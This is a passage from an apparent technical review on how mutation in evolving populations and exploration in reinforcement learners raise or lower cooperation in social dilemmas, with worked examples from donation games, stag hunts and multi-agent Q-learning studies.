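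Mutation can also sustain cooperation by supplying a strategy that would otherwise disappear. *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues, 2009) showed this for public goods games, in which group members can contribute to a common pot. In the model, some agents could contribute and also punish those who did not. At low mutation rates, cooperation evolved only if agents could opt out of the game. At moderate rates, cooperation often reached high levels even when everyone had to play.

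Suppose five players can each put 1 into a pot, which is then tripled and split equally among all five. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own contribution, so it loses 0.4 by contributing. If a tenth of the population are punishers, and each fines every defector in its group 1, a defector with four partners expects to pay 0.4 in fines. When punishers are more common than that, contributing pays better than defecting. But punishers also pay to impose fines, so they earn less than cooperators who leave the fining to others. If mutation is rare, copying eliminates the punishers and then nothing deters defectors, whereas frequent mutation keeps producing new punishers.

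Opting out is a different remedy, and it works at low mutation rates. According to García and Traulsen, punishers drift towards plain cooperation, and defectors then invade. Loners, who opt out, do better than defectors and replace them, after which cooperators or punishers can return.

### High cooperation when the benefit barely exceeds the cost

In the public goods game, full cooperation is unstable without continual mutation. In a repeated donation game, cooperation can be an equilibrium, so mutation might help a population find it and stay there. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) tested this at benefit-to-cost ratios where earlier models had produced little cooperation.

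Their agents play an infinitely repeated donation game and respond only to the partner's last move. A strategy is a pair (p, q), where p is the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and q is the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. Always defect is (0, 0), always cooperate is (1, 1) and tit-for-tat is (1, 0). Generous tit-for-tat is (1, q) with q between 0 and 1, so it sometimes forgives defection. In the main simulations, 100 or 200 agents with β = 10 start with random strategies. In each generation, every agent either draws a new random strategy, with probability u, or considers copying a random role model. The simulations run for at least a billion updates, so the averages hardly depend on the initial strategies.

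When mutation is vanishingly rare, agents cooperate little unless b is more than twice c. At a mutation rate of 1%, cooperation is high even when b is less than twice c. With 100 agents, cooperation peaks at mutation rates between 1% and 3%, depending on b/c. When agents condition on both players' last moves, which lets them play win-stay lose-shift, it peaks at 3% to 5%. Tkadlec and colleagues obtained high cooperation with b/c barely above one, whereas win-stay lose-shift can sustain cooperation only if b/c exceeds two, no matter how patient the players are.

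At some mutation rates, agents cooperate far more often than they would by choosing at random. If all updates are random, they cooperate half the time. As the mutation rate declines, cooperation first drops towards zero, then jumps to nearly 100% at a rate of around 10%, and drops towards zero again at around 0.01%.

Tkadlec and colleagues traced this pattern to two effects, using a smaller model whose only strategies are always defect, always cooperate and generous tit-for-tat. The model has 100 agents, b is 1, c is 0.7, and generous tit-for-tat forgives with probability 0.1. At mutation rates between about 2.5% and 6.3%, most agents play generous tit-for-tat and the cooperation rate is about 90%. At rates of 0.4% or below, almost all agents defect almost all of the time.

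One effect of mutation is to undermine defection. Among defectors, a generous tit-for-tat player loses a little because it sometimes forgives. It earns more than a defector only once about 26% of the population plays the same way. At a mutation rate of 5%, an average of 1.7 new generous players appear per generation. At 0.1%, one appears about every 30 generations, and its descendants will usually die out before the next appears. When mutants appear more often, they can accumulate until they reach the threshold.

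Mutation also protects cooperation once it is established. Without defectors, generous tit-for-tat and always cooperate earn the same, so unconditional cooperators can spread by drift. When they exceed about 22% of the population, a rare defector earns more than the cooperators around it. But if mutation keeps a few defectors in the population, unconditional cooperators earn less than generous players, because they lose 0.7 per round to a defector while generous tit-for-tat loses only 0.07. With two defectors among the 100 agents, an unconditional cooperator that compares itself with a generous player switches to generous tit-for-tat with a probability of 53%, while a generous player switches to always cooperate with a probability of 47%. Over many comparisons, this small bias is enough to counteract the drift.

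The same payoffs explain why too much mutation is harmful. In an even mix of the three strategies, always defect earns 0.37 per round, generous tit-for-tat 0.18 and always cooperate −0.03. Defectors do well by exploiting the unconditional cooperators that mutation introduces. At somewhat lower mutation rates, selection can keep those cooperators rare.

Further variations support this explanation. When Tkadlec and colleagues removed the strategy always cooperate, leaving only always defect and generous tit-for-tat, cooperation no longer fell and then rose as the mutation rate increased. When they replaced always cooperate with a second copy of always defect, cooperation was high at all sufficiently low mutation rates. So unconditional cooperators bring cooperation down when mutation is rare. The defecting mutants that appear at higher rates help because unconditional cooperators do badly against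 them.

Tkadlec and colleagues also prove that, as mutation becomes vanishingly rare, a large population with these three strategies spends virtually all its time defecting, for any cost and any degree of forgiveness. This seems to differ from the earlier finding that populations mostly play tit-for-tat because escaping defection becomes much harder as the population and the intensity of selection grow. Escaping took three mutants in the ten-round example above, but takes about 26 here. García and Traulsen likewise found that tit-for-tat was the most common strategy over a wide range of selection intensities, but that always defect prevailed when selection was very strong.

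At some intermediate mutation rates in the three-strategy model, the population still clusters near either always defect or generous tit-for-tat, and a higher average means that it spends more time in the cooperative cluster. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, found a comparable switch between a cooperative and a defecting end point. In their model, the switch depends on the mutation rate, memory and how quickly new players replace old ones.

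### Which mutants arise from which parents

Most of these models assume that a mutant is equally likely to adopt any strategy. Bergin and Lipman's theorem showed that unequal error rates can reverse a prediction as errors become vanishingly rare. García and Traulsen make the same point for mutation rates that are small but positive. In the risky stag hunt with 30 agents, a single defector is e^(17β) times as likely to take over a cooperating population as the reverse. If β = 0.1, cooperation is more common than defection when defectors mutate into cooperators at least 5.5 times as often as cooperators mutate into defectors. If β = 1, the ratio must be about 24 million. A moderate mutation bias can make up for a disadvantage in payoffs, but only if selection is fairly weak.

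García and Traulsen compared plausible kinds of mutation by simulating a repeated prisoner's dilemma with eight strategies. They wrote each strategy as three binary digits for the first move, the reply to cooperation and the reply to defection, where 0 means cooperate and 1 means defect. Tit-for-tat is 001 and always defect is 111. Uniform mutation can turn a strategy into any of the other seven, while bitwise mutation changes only one digit at a time, so each strategy has three possible mutants.

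Bitwise mutation produced substantially less cooperation, and always defect overtook tit-for-tat at a much lower intensity of selection. One reason is that a defector can no longer turn directly into a tit-for-tat player, because their codes differ in two digits. The population must first pass through 101, which defects once and then copies the partner, or 011, which cooperates once and then always defects. Among permanent defectors, 101 earns no more than they do, and 011 earns less. The type of mutation also affected the results when mutations were more frequent.

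Other restrictions on mutation can matter just as much. In a public goods game with punishment and the option to abstain, uniform mutation and strong selection led to populations dominated by punishers. When García and Traulsen made loners, the players who abstain, less likely than others to try a new strategy, abstaining could become more common than playing. One could interpret this as risk aversion, since playing risks losses that abstaining avoids.

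These results make the size of the benefit from intermediate mutation hard to predict, but they do not refute the benefit, which persisted in the three-strategy model of Tkadlec and colleagues when mutants were disproportionately defectors. A mutation rate of 2% changes a population quite differently if mutants are small variations on their parents than if they are drawn at random from all strategies. To predict the benefit in an artificial system, one would have to know how the training method changes strategies, as well as how often.

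### When mutants favour defectors

*When and how does mutation-generated variation promote the evolution of cooperation?* (2019) questions whether variation generally favours cooperators. It analyses finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas in infinite populations and distinguishes two effects of mutation on an agent. The direct effect comes from playing against new mutants before selection has acted on them, and the indirect effect from playing against their descendants.

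In a model by McNamara and colleagues, summarised by Tkadlec and colleagues, variation encourages cooperation. Two players can cooperate for a known maximum number of rounds, but the game ends as soon as either defects. Each strategy specifies how long to cooperate before defecting. If everyone plans to defect in the same round, a player does better by defecting one round earlier, and repeating this argument leads to immediate defection. If mutation keeps producing partners who would cooperate for longer, a player who defects early gives up the benefits of many more rounds of cooperation, so more patient strategies do better.

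The 2019 study argues that this is not the usual case, because random mutants usually benefit unconditional defectors most. For example, over ten rounds of the standard donation game against an even mix of García and Traulsen's eight strategies, always defect earns 20 on average, more than any other strategy in the set, while tit-for-tat earns 16. Always defect does so well because it exploits the many mutants that cooperate regardless of how their partner treats them. If the mix contains only always defect, always cooperate and tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat earns 19.7 and always defect only 14.7. Small sets of strategies can therefore make random variation look more favourable to reciprocity than it is. García and Traulsen object to this three-strategy set for a similar reason, since two of its strategies cooperate fully with themselves and each other.

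Mutation can still help cooperation through the mutants' descendants. In the 2019 study's simulations, cooperative strategies invaded populations of defectors under special conditions such as intermediate mutation rates, even though the direct effect favoured the defectors. This fits the first effect in Tkadlec and colleagues' model, where generous mutants need to multiply before their strategy benefits them.

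But the answer depends on what counts as cooperation. The higher level of cooperation in the 2019 simulations came from agents that exploited others' willingness to cooperate, rather than from agents that triggered reciprocity. The study calls this "exploitative cooperation". An average cooperation rate cannot distinguish it from reciprocity, because the rate measures how many moves are cooperative, not who benefits from them. In the model with generous tit-for-tat, the high average comes mostly from reciprocators.

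Frequent mutation can also destroy the conditions that cooperators need. In *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, agents carry visible tags, and cooperators help only partners with the same tag. They can thrive as long as some tag has no defectors, which is no longer the case if mutation keeps producing defectors with every tag. Cooperation still evolved at high mutation rates in the simulations, but only when the benefit-to-cost ratio was high enough. Diversity removes the cooperators' advantage here, whereas in the repeated game it removes the advantage that unconditional cooperators have over more careful ones.

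### Signals before the game

Mutation can help even without repeated play if agents can communicate and interact mainly with their neighbours. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates 2,500 agents who decide whether to send a free, non-binding signal of cooperation and then play a donation game. A strategy specifies whether to signal, whether to cooperate if the partner signals, and whether to cooperate if the partner stays silent, which gives eight strategies. Each strategy carries a small payoff deduction for reasoning, except for signalling and always cooperating, and staying silent and always defecting.

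Each agent had about four neighbours on a lattice, a small-world network (mostly local links with some shortcuts) or a random network. With probability μ, an updating agent drew a random strategy, and otherwise it considered copying a neighbour. Song and colleagues call the random draw exploration, but it is mutation in the sense used so far. They ran each simulation for 30,000 generations and averaged the results over the last 5,000.

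Without mutation, most simulations ended in either full cooperation or full defection. With mutation, far fewer ended without any cooperation, and many settled at intermediate levels. Average cooperation was highest at a mutation rate of around 0.1% on all three networks. At higher rates, it fell and then rose towards 50% as behaviour became random.

The population again moves in a cycle:

1. Agents who signal and cooperate only with other signallers invade the silent defectors. They cooperate with one another and cannot be exploited by silence.
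2. Agents who signal and always cooperate replace them, because they achieve the same cooperation without the reasoning cost.
3. Silent agents who defect against signallers but cooperate with other silent agents exploit these unconditional cooperators.
4. Silent defectors exploit those agents in turn, and the cycle starts again.

In time series that started from full defection, the population stayed there at a mutation rate of 0.001%. At 0.01% cooperation rose very high, but long periods of defection separated the peaks. At 1% or more, mutants appeared everywhere at once and broke up clusters of cooperators before they could grow. A rate of 0.1% ended defection quickly without breaking up the clusters. On the lattice, conditional cooperators formed the outer edge of these clusters and shielded the unconditional cooperators inside.

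A rate of 0.1% among 2,500 agents produces 2.5 mutants per generation, similar to the one to three mutants at the best rates in Tkadlec and colleagues' population of 100. This may be a coincidence, because a cluster on a lattice is affected by how often mutants appear in or near it, which does not depend on the size of the whole population.

The benefit also depends strongly on the network. When every agent could meet every other, there was no cooperation without mutation and only a trivial amount with it. On scale-free networks, where a few agents have very many neighbours, cooperation was nearly complete without mutation and declined steadily as the mutation rate rose. Song and colleagues suggest that mutation disrupts the well-connected cooperators who sustain cooperation in these networks.

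The games were also fairly favourable to cooperation. The main simulations used values of c/(b − c) up to 0.3, so b was at least 4.3 times c, slightly more than in the standard donation game. Towards the upper end of the tested costs and temptations, no mutation rate was clearly best. If reasoning costs too much, conditional cooperators die out, and the remaining agents face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma that mutation cannot solve.

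## Does exploration make reinforcement learners cooperate or defect?

Exploration affects individual learners roughly as mutation affects a population, and it can likewise increase or reduce cooperation. It pushes each agent towards playing all actions equally often, so agents learn against partly random partners. This tends to favour whichever action does better against such partners. That action is cooperation in the easy stag hunt but defection in the repeated donation game, where a partner who moves at random cannot reward cooperation or punish defection. Exploration also determines how often agents test the action they do not prefer. If they test it too rarely, they can keep cooperating when defection would give a higher payoff.

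### How learners explore

The Q-learners described so far are ε-greedy, so they explore equally often however low they value the alternative. Under softmax exploration, the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the temperature τ sets the amount of exploration. The learner from the first worked update valued cooperating at 20 and defecting at 19.5. With ε = 0.1, it defects in 5% of rounds. With softmax, it defects in 38% of rounds at τ = 1 and in 0.7% at τ = 0.1. If the difference in value grows from 0.5 to 5, the ε-greedy learner still defects in 5% of rounds, but the softmax learner at τ = 1 defects in only 0.7%. Like agents under the log-linear rule, softmax learners rarely choose an action that they value much less than the best one.

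A related method rewards randomness directly. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies actor-critic learners, in which a critic estimates the value of each action and an actor adjusts the action probabilities. The actor maximises expected value plus η times the entropy of its choices. Entropy measures how evenly the actor spreads probability over the actions. At any equilibrium where these agents still mix their actions, they follow a softmax policy with temperature η.

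If x is an agent's probability of cooperating, and one measures time in units of the learning rate, the average path of learning is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(value of cooperating − value of defecting) + ηx(1 − x) log[(1 − x)/x]

The first term is the replicator equation, with one agent's probability in place of a population's share of cooperators. The second term moves x toward one half. Geng and colleagues call the first term selection and the second mutation. Leonardos and Piliouras (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, analyse an equation of the same form as a model of Q-learning with softmax exploration.

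In one round of the donation game, cooperating is always worth c less than defecting, so x settles at 1/(1 + exp(c/η)). With c = 1, the agents cooperate 12% of the time at η = 0.5, 27% at η = 1 and 45% at η = 5. As with mutation in the two-strategy donation game, this extra cooperation comes only from randomness.

The analogy with mutation is weaker in repeated games. A mutant in Tkadlec and colleagues' model keeps its new strategy for a while, so generous players can accumulate until their strategy becomes advantageous. An exploring learner makes one unusual move and then returns to its old strategy, unless the result changes its estimates. Geng and colleagues point out that success in complex tasks often requires a coordinated series of actions, which more randomness in single actions may not produce and may even disrupt. Exploration therefore may not help reciprocity at the same rates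 that mutation does.

### How a change in exploration can switch the equilibrium

In another paper, *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng and colleagues work out which strategies remain equilibria when both agents explore. For each candidate strategy, they compute the value of each action if both agents follow the strategy but explore at rate ε. If the strategy prescribes the more valuable action in every situation, it is a stable equilibrium, meaning noise-free learners with nearby estimates move back to it. If it prescribes the less valuable action in any situation, no learner can settle on it.

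In a stag hunt, the break-even shares determine which equilibria survive exploration. A partner who prefers to defect still cooperates with probability ε/2. In the easy stag hunt, cooperation is the better reply once this probability exceeds 1/7, so mutual defection stops being an equilibrium when ε exceeds 2/7. Mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium at any exploration rate. In the risky stag hunt, cooperation is the better reply only if the partner cooperates with probability above 2/3. A partner who prefers to cooperate does so with probability 1 − ε/2, so mutual cooperation stops being an equilibrium when ε exceeds 2/3, and mutual defection always remains one. Enough exploration removes the equilibrium that is not risk-dominant, because the risk-dominant action is the better reply to a partner who plays each action half the time.

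A temporary increase in exploration can have a permanent effect. Suppose two softmax learners are defecting in the easy stag hunt at a temperature of 0.1. If the temperature rises to 0.2, they still almost always defect. But above about 0.23, the defecting equilibrium vanishes and they move to cooperation. If the temperature then falls back to 0.1, they keep cooperating, because mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium at that temperature. Similarly, cooperating learners in the risky stag hunt stop cooperating once the temperature passes about 0.32, and they do not resume when it falls again.

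Leonardos and Piliouras study these jumps with catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems in which a tiny change in a parameter makes an equilibrium disappear. They emphasise that the outcome depends on the whole history of exploration, not only its final level. They also prove that for any number M, however large, there are games and ranges of starting points where a period of exploration multiplies every agent's long-run payoff by at least M, and others where it divides every payoff by at least M.

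The stag hunts show why. Adding the earlier bonus of 100 for each agent whose partner cooperates leaves the jumps at the same temperatures, but exploration can now lower each agent's payoff from 104 to 2 in the risky game and raise it from 1 to 108 in the easy one.

One agent's exploration can be enough to give its partner a reason to cooperate. If one defecting learner in the easy stag hunt raises its temperature above about 0.56, it cooperates more than one time in seven. Its partner then does better by cooperating, even if that partner hardly explores.

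### How much exploration reciprocity can survive

In the repeated donation game, exploration interferes with the punishments that make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose both agents play win-stay lose-shift and both have just cooperated. An agent that defects now saves c. But its defection lowers the probability that the two moves match by 1 − ε, and a mismatch means that both agents intend to defect in the next round. In that round the partner is less likely to cooperate, again by 1 − ε, which reduces the agent's expected payoff by b(1 − ε), although the agent saves c by defecting as well. After that, the expected payoffs are the same. Cooperating is therefore worth more if

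γ(1 − ε)[b(1 − ε) − c] > c, or γ > c/[(1 − ε)(b(1 − ε) − c)]

which is the condition that Geng and colleagues derive. Exploration makes defection less likely to trigger the punishment and also makes the punishment milder.

For grim trigger, Geng and colleagues find both a lower and an upper bound:

2c/[b(1 − ε)(2 − ε)] < γ < 2c/[(1 − ε)(bε + 2c)]

Impatient agents give little weight to later punishment, which explains both the lower bound and the condition for win-stay lose-shift. The upper bound arises because cooperation, once it breaks down, resumes only if both agents cooperate by accident at the same time. A sufficiently patient agent would rather keep cooperating until its partner explores, so it no longer plays grim trigger.

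The next table gives these conditions for the standard donation game. The last two columns show how often the agents cooperate in the long run, counting exploratory moves, if both play the strategy.

| ε | Win-stay lose-shift needs γ above | Grim trigger needs γ between | Cooperation, win-stay lose-shift | Cooperation, grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.25 and 0.99 | 99% | 0.7% |
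| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.29 and 0.93 | 86% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.35 and 0.89 | 76% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.42 and 0.89 | 67% | 20% |
| 0.4 | Impossible | 0.52 and 0.93 | – | 26% |

Above an exploration rate ε of about 0.36, win-stay lose-shift is not an equilibrium, however patient the agents are. Grim trigger can remain an equilibrium up to about 0.63, but it produces little cooperation because agents leave mutual cooperation far more easily than they return to it. Mutual cooperation occurs in only a fraction ε/4 of rounds. At ε = 0.1, grim trigger agents cooperate in 7% of rounds, compared with 5% for agents who always defect except when exploring. Grim trigger counts as a cooperative equilibrium under the formal conditions, but exploring agents who have learned it mostly defect.

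With a discount factor of 0.9, win-stay lose-shift and grim trigger are both equilibria when the exploration rate is below 1/6. Only win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium between 1/6 and 1/3, and only grim trigger is one between 1/3 and 0.6. Neither is an equilibrium above 0.6. Moderate exploration can therefore remove grim trigger, the brittle equilibrium, while keeping win-stay lose-shift, which is robust.

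Simulations by Geng and colleagues fit this pattern. Their agents played a donation game with b = 5, c = 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.999, while ε fell from 1 to 0.01 during training. At ε = 0.01, grim trigger is an equilibrium only if γ is below 0.985, so it was not an equilibrium in these simulations. Averaged over 100 runs, agents that began by always defecting moved to win-stay lose-shift. The stability conditions cannot explain why these agents stopped always defecting. Geng and colleagues attribute the change to sampling noise.

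Always defect is an equilibrium at every exploration rate and every discount factor. Exploration makes the partner's moves more random, but they still don't depend on what the agent does, so cooperating still lowers the agent's payoff by c and brings no later benefit. For the same reason, always cooperate is never an equilibrium.

Exploration does not help tit-for-tat induce cooperation either. A tit-for-tat partner reacts only to the agent's latest move, so the agent's best reply is still either to always cooperate or to always defect. Exploration only raises the discount factor above which cooperating is better, from c/b to c/[b(1 − ε)].

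Learners may not reach an equilibrium even when these conditions allow it. In a review, Zheng and colleagues describe simulations of two Q-learners at ε = 0.01 in what amounts to a donation game with b = 1.2 and c = 0.2. By the formula, win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium for any γ above about 0.2. Yet cooperation was high only when agents combined a long-term outlook with a low learning rate. When agents quickly overwrote past experience, a partner's unpredictable moves disrupted coordination and defection prevailed. The formula doesn't cover this kind of failure because it assumes very small learning rates.

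### Cooperation that depends on too little exploration

Q-learners can also cooperate in the one-shot donation game, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Geng and colleagues show that two learners that start with the same estimates and update after every round can remain at a "pseudo-equilibrium", where both actions look equally good and both agents cooperate most of the time.

Suppose b = 4, c = 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0, so that each estimate is simply an expected reward. While both agents prefer cooperation, cooperating earns 2.8 on average and defecting would earn 3.8. While both prefer defection, cooperating earns −0.8 and defecting earns 0.2. Learning then goes in a loop:

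1. Both agents prefer cooperation. Each tests defection about once in 20 rounds, and these tests slowly raise its estimate towards 3.8.
2. The estimate for defecting overtakes the estimate for cooperating. Because their estimates are identical, both agents switch to defection together.
3. They now earn only 0.2 on average from defecting and do so in almost every round, so its estimate falls quickly. They rarely cooperate, so the estimate for cooperating barely changes.
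4. Cooperation looks better again, and both agents return to it.

When the learning rate is small, the swings become tiny and both estimates stay at about 2.80. The agents prefer cooperation 98% of the time and cooperate in 93% of rounds. But a single agent that always defected would gain 1 in every round. The learners do not learn this because their estimate of defection mixes a few profitable defections against a cooperator with many unprofitable ones against another defector.

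The pseudo-equilibrium exists only if ε is below 1 − √(c/b), which is 0.5 in this example. With more exploration, agents update both estimates at similar rates, and the loop no longer brings them back to cooperation. As ε approaches 0.5 from below, they cooperate in about half of all rounds. When ε is just above 0.5, they can settle only on defection, and exploration makes them cooperate in about 25% of rounds.

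Starting values also matter. If exploration is very rare and both agents start with the same values, they end up defecting only if they initially prefer defection and value cooperation at less than mutual defection earns. Otherwise, they end up cooperating. The same kind of optimism turned two defectors into cooperators in the earlier example with starting values of 5 and −1.

The assumption of identical estimates is strong. If one agent switched to defection before the other, it would earn about 3.8 from exploiting its partner, and its estimate for defection would rise instead of falling. Two learners with their own random draws could easily switch to defection at different times, and the derivation does not show how long their cooperation would last.

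But raising the exploration rate does not reliably distinguish this false cooperation from reciprocity. In the standard donation game, win-stay lose-shift breaks down at an exploration rate of about 0.36, before the pseudo-equilibrium does. A better test is to make one trained agent defect and see whether it gains over the following rounds. A similar question arises in research on pricing algorithms, where prices may stay high because the algorithms punish price cuts or because they have rarely tried cutting prices.

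### Two learners whom exploration helps

Two studies from 2026 reached seemingly opposite conclusions about exploration in social dilemmas. In the actor-critic study by Geng and colleagues, two agents are in either a prosperous or a degraded state. In the prosperous state, they play a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. Any defection moves them to the degraded state, where both earn nothing whatever they do. They have a 5% chance of returning to the prosperous state in each round, so after a defection they earn nothing for 20 rounds on average.

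With a discount factor of 0.9 and weak exploration (η = 0.5), the agents reached cooperation from only about half of starting policies. At η = 1.5, they reached it from every starting policy that gave both actions some probability. At η = 3 and 5.5, exploration was strong enough to undermine cooperation.

Solving the study's equations shows why. If both agents cooperate with the same probability in the prosperous state, cooperating is worth more than defecting once that probability exceeds about 48%. Exploration pulls the agents towards 50%, just above that threshold. The defecting equilibrium disappears when η passes about 0.9, and the prospect of staying in the prosperous state then leads the agents to cooperate almost fully. At η = 3, there is a second stable equilibrium at about 52% cooperation, and agents who both start below about 82% end up there. At η = 5.5, all agents end up cooperating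 about half the time.

But exploration does not help cooperation at every discount factor. At γ = 0.5, the break-even probability from the same equations is about 64%. Cooperation is still an equilibrium when the agents explore little, but more exploration pulls their probability of cooperating toward 50%, which is below the break-even point. When η exceeds about 0.74, the cooperative equilibrium disappears, and the agents cooperate less than half the time wherever they start. The study's main example is therefore a favourable case, because cooperation is narrowly the better choice when both agents cooperate at random half the time.

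Exploration also weakens the influence of an agent's initial preferences, which in these equations shrinks in proportion to exp(−ηt). An agent therefore keeps a strong preference only if the preferred action continues to be worth more, which makes the outcome less sensitive to the seed. Geng and colleagues found the same in a two-state version of matching pennies, a game of pure conflict in which one player wants the two moves to match and the other wants them to differ. With γ = 0.95 and no exploration, tiny differences in the starting policies grew until the learning paths separated. With η = 0.1, all ten randomly chosen starts led to the same equilibrium.

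All of this describes the average path of learning when the critic's estimates are always accurate for the current policies and each agent has its own policy. Larger systems often meet neither condition.

### 900 learners whom exploration harms

*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) studies 900 agents on a 30-by-30 lattice, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. The agents shared one deep Q-network, which estimates action values with a neural network instead of a table. The network's input was the last move of the agent and each neighbour, and it was trained on the agents' pooled experience.

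Mutual cooperation gave each agent a payoff of 1, and mutual defection gave 0. An agent that cooperated alone lost D, and one that defected alone received 1 + D, with D ranging from 0.1 to 0.4. This is a donation game with cost c = D and benefit b = 1 + D. At D = 0.25, a value used in several tests, the benefit is five times the cost, as in the actor-critic study.

The agents chose their moves by softmax, with a temperature that fell steadily over 95,000 training steps. Weng and Lee measured exploration by the average temperature in the first half of this schedule. After training, they stopped all learning, recorded cooperation for 5,000 steps at a temperature of 0.1, and averaged the results over 30 seeds.

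Cooperation was fairly high when the average temperature was no more than 0.2, and fell steadily as exploration increased. It declined more at higher values of D. The pattern was similar for populations of 1,600 and 2,500, and nearly identical on the lattice and on modular and random networks in which every agent had four neighbours. On small-world networks, cooperation was low at every level of exploration.

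The network's training remained stable and its value estimates stayed within bounds, but the difference in value between cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero as exploration increased. If two actions differ in value by 0.05, an agent at a temperature of 0.1 picks the better one only 62% of the time. Part of the decline in cooperation may therefore reflect indifference between the two actions rather than a learned preference for defection. Weng and Lee set the threshold for collapse at 55% cooperation when all agents share a network, which is close to the 50% expected from random choice.

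### Which differences explain the conflict?

In both studies, very strong exploration harms cooperation. Their results for moderate exploration conflict, and the experiments behind those results differ in much more than the number of agents.

| | Actor-critic study | Shared-network study |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 2, each with its own policy | 900, all using one network |
| Discount factor | 0.9 in the main example | 0.99 |
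| What follows a defection | About 20 rounds without rewards | Whatever the neighbours have learned to do |
| Exploration | Constant | Declines during training |
| Cooperation with weak exploration | From about half of all starts | Fairly high on average |
| Effect of moderate exploration | Cooperation from every start | Less cooperation |

The most important difference is probably what follows a defection. After a defection, the actor-critic agents lose their rewards under a fixed rule of the game, however randomly the partner behaves. On the lattice, defection has lasting consequences only if the neighbours respond to it. Exploration makes their responses less predictable, and each neighbour also reacts to three other agents.

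Results for ε-greedy learners support this explanation. Geng and colleagues also analysed a donation game whose benefit depends on the state of the environment, where mutual cooperation leads to the better state and any defection leads to the worse one. If the benefits in the two states differ by 3 and cooperation costs 1, cooperating in both states is an equilibrium when γ > 4/[3(2 − ε)²]. When exploration is very rare, this requires γ > 1/3, the same as for win-stay lose-shift in the standard donation game. At ε = 0.3, the environmental version requires only γ > 0.46, compared with 0.79 for win-stay lose-shift. At ε = 0.4 it requires 0.52, while win-stay lose-shift is no longer possible. So cooperation tolerates much more exploration when defection leads to a worse environment than when the partner has to punish it.

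The studies also differ in how much exploration could increase cooperation. The two actor-critic learners often got stuck in defection when they explored little, and moderate exploration got them out. The agents on the lattice already cooperated fairly often at low exploration, so there was less room for improvement. Some of the 30 seeds may still have ended in defection at that level, but Weng and Lee report averages, which can hide such a split.

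Weng and Lee attribute the decline in cooperation to the shared network, and they have good evidence for one part of this explanation. The network's input did not distinguish early training from late training, although four cooperating neighbours mean something different when everyone is exploring heavily. When they added the current temperature and the stage of training to the input, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased and even rose slightly. Adding only one of the two helped at some levels of exploration but not at others. Since nothing else about the learning method or the game changed, missing information must have caused much of the decline.

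The evidence against sharing a network in itself is weaker. Weng and Lee divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. As exploration increased, the range of payoffs at which the agents passed a fixed cooperation threshold first shrank and then partly recovered, whereas with a single network it only shrank. Splitting the network thus made cooperation less sensitive to exploration, but the grouped agents cooperated so much less overall that Weng and Lee had to set the threshold at 15% instead of 55%.

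The declining temperature also complicates the comparison, because a schedule with a higher average temperature leaves the network less time to learn from agents who behave nearly as they will in the final test. Most of its training is then with neighbours who act partly at random, against whom defecting is the better strategy. Running the lattice game at several constant temperatures, or training for longer at the final temperature, would separate the effect of exploration from the effect of the schedule.

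### What if the exploration rate itself evolves?

So far, a designer has set the exploration rate or its schedule. If agents could instead copy the exploration rates of higher earners, the standard donation game suggests that exploration would decline in both regimes.

Suppose everybody defects and one agent explores at a rate of 0.1. It cooperates in 5% of rounds, which lowers its average payoff by 0.05 per round and raises its partner's by 0.20. Agents who explore less earn more, so lower rates spread. The same happens among agents who play win-stay lose-shift. If both explore at a rate of 0.1, each earns 2.59 per round. An agent that stops exploring while its partner continues earns 2.67, because it sets off fewer rounds of punishment.

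As exploration declines, win-stay lose-shift becomes easier to sustain. But agents in a defecting population also stop trying cooperation. Each population then tends to stay in the regime it was in when exploration faded, and early chance events matter more.

Exploration could still be worthwhile if it helped a pair escape from defection, since mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 per round and exploring lowers an agent's payoff by only 0.05. But the partner would gain just as much from the escape without exploring, so each agent does best if the other one explores. Choosing an exploration rate can therefore become a social dilemma too, and agents who copy whoever currently earns most will explore too little to leave defection.

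## Can sampling noise carry learners out of mutual defection?

Sampling noise is the random variation in which moves and rewards go into an update. It can carry two learners out of mutual defection if a few lucky rounds make cooperation look better to both at about the same time, and if cooperating then brings enough reward for them to continue. How often this happens depends on how much each update changes the learners, how many rounds it averages over, and how much evidence they have about cooperation, which they rarely try.

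### Lucky runs that reinforce themselves

Sociologists described this kind of escape from mutual defection well before the recent work on Q-learners. Flache and Macy (2002) found that two standard models of learning, the Bush-Mosteller and Roth-Erev models, both predict "stochastic collusion". The players' behaviour drifts at random until they happen to cooperate with each other for a while, and this cooperation then reinforces itself.

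An agent in the Bush-Mosteller model has only a probability of cooperating and an aspiration level, the payoff above which it is satisfied. It doesn't estimate the value of each action. As *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* describes for a variant of the model, a satisfactory payoff moves the probability of the action just taken toward 1, and an unsatisfactory payoff moves it toward 0. The step is larger when the payoff is further from the aspiration level.

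*Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) replicated this model. Its main example is a prisoner's dilemma with (R, S, T, P) = (3, 0, 4, 1) and an aspiration level of 2. Both players are satisfied after mutual cooperation and dissatisfied after mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector is very satisfied and the cooperator very dissatisfied.

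With a learning rate of 0.5, each round changes both players' probability of cooperating in one of two ways:

- If the players make the same move, the probability rises by a quarter of its distance to 1. Joint cooperation encourages cooperation, and joint defection discourages defection by the same amount.
- If they make different moves, the probability falls by half, because the defector learns to defect more and the cooperator learns to cooperate less.

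On average, these changes cancel out when both players cooperate 37% of the time. Above 37%, the average change lowers the probability of cooperation, even when the players almost always cooperate. From the average alone, one would expect the players to stay near 37% forever.

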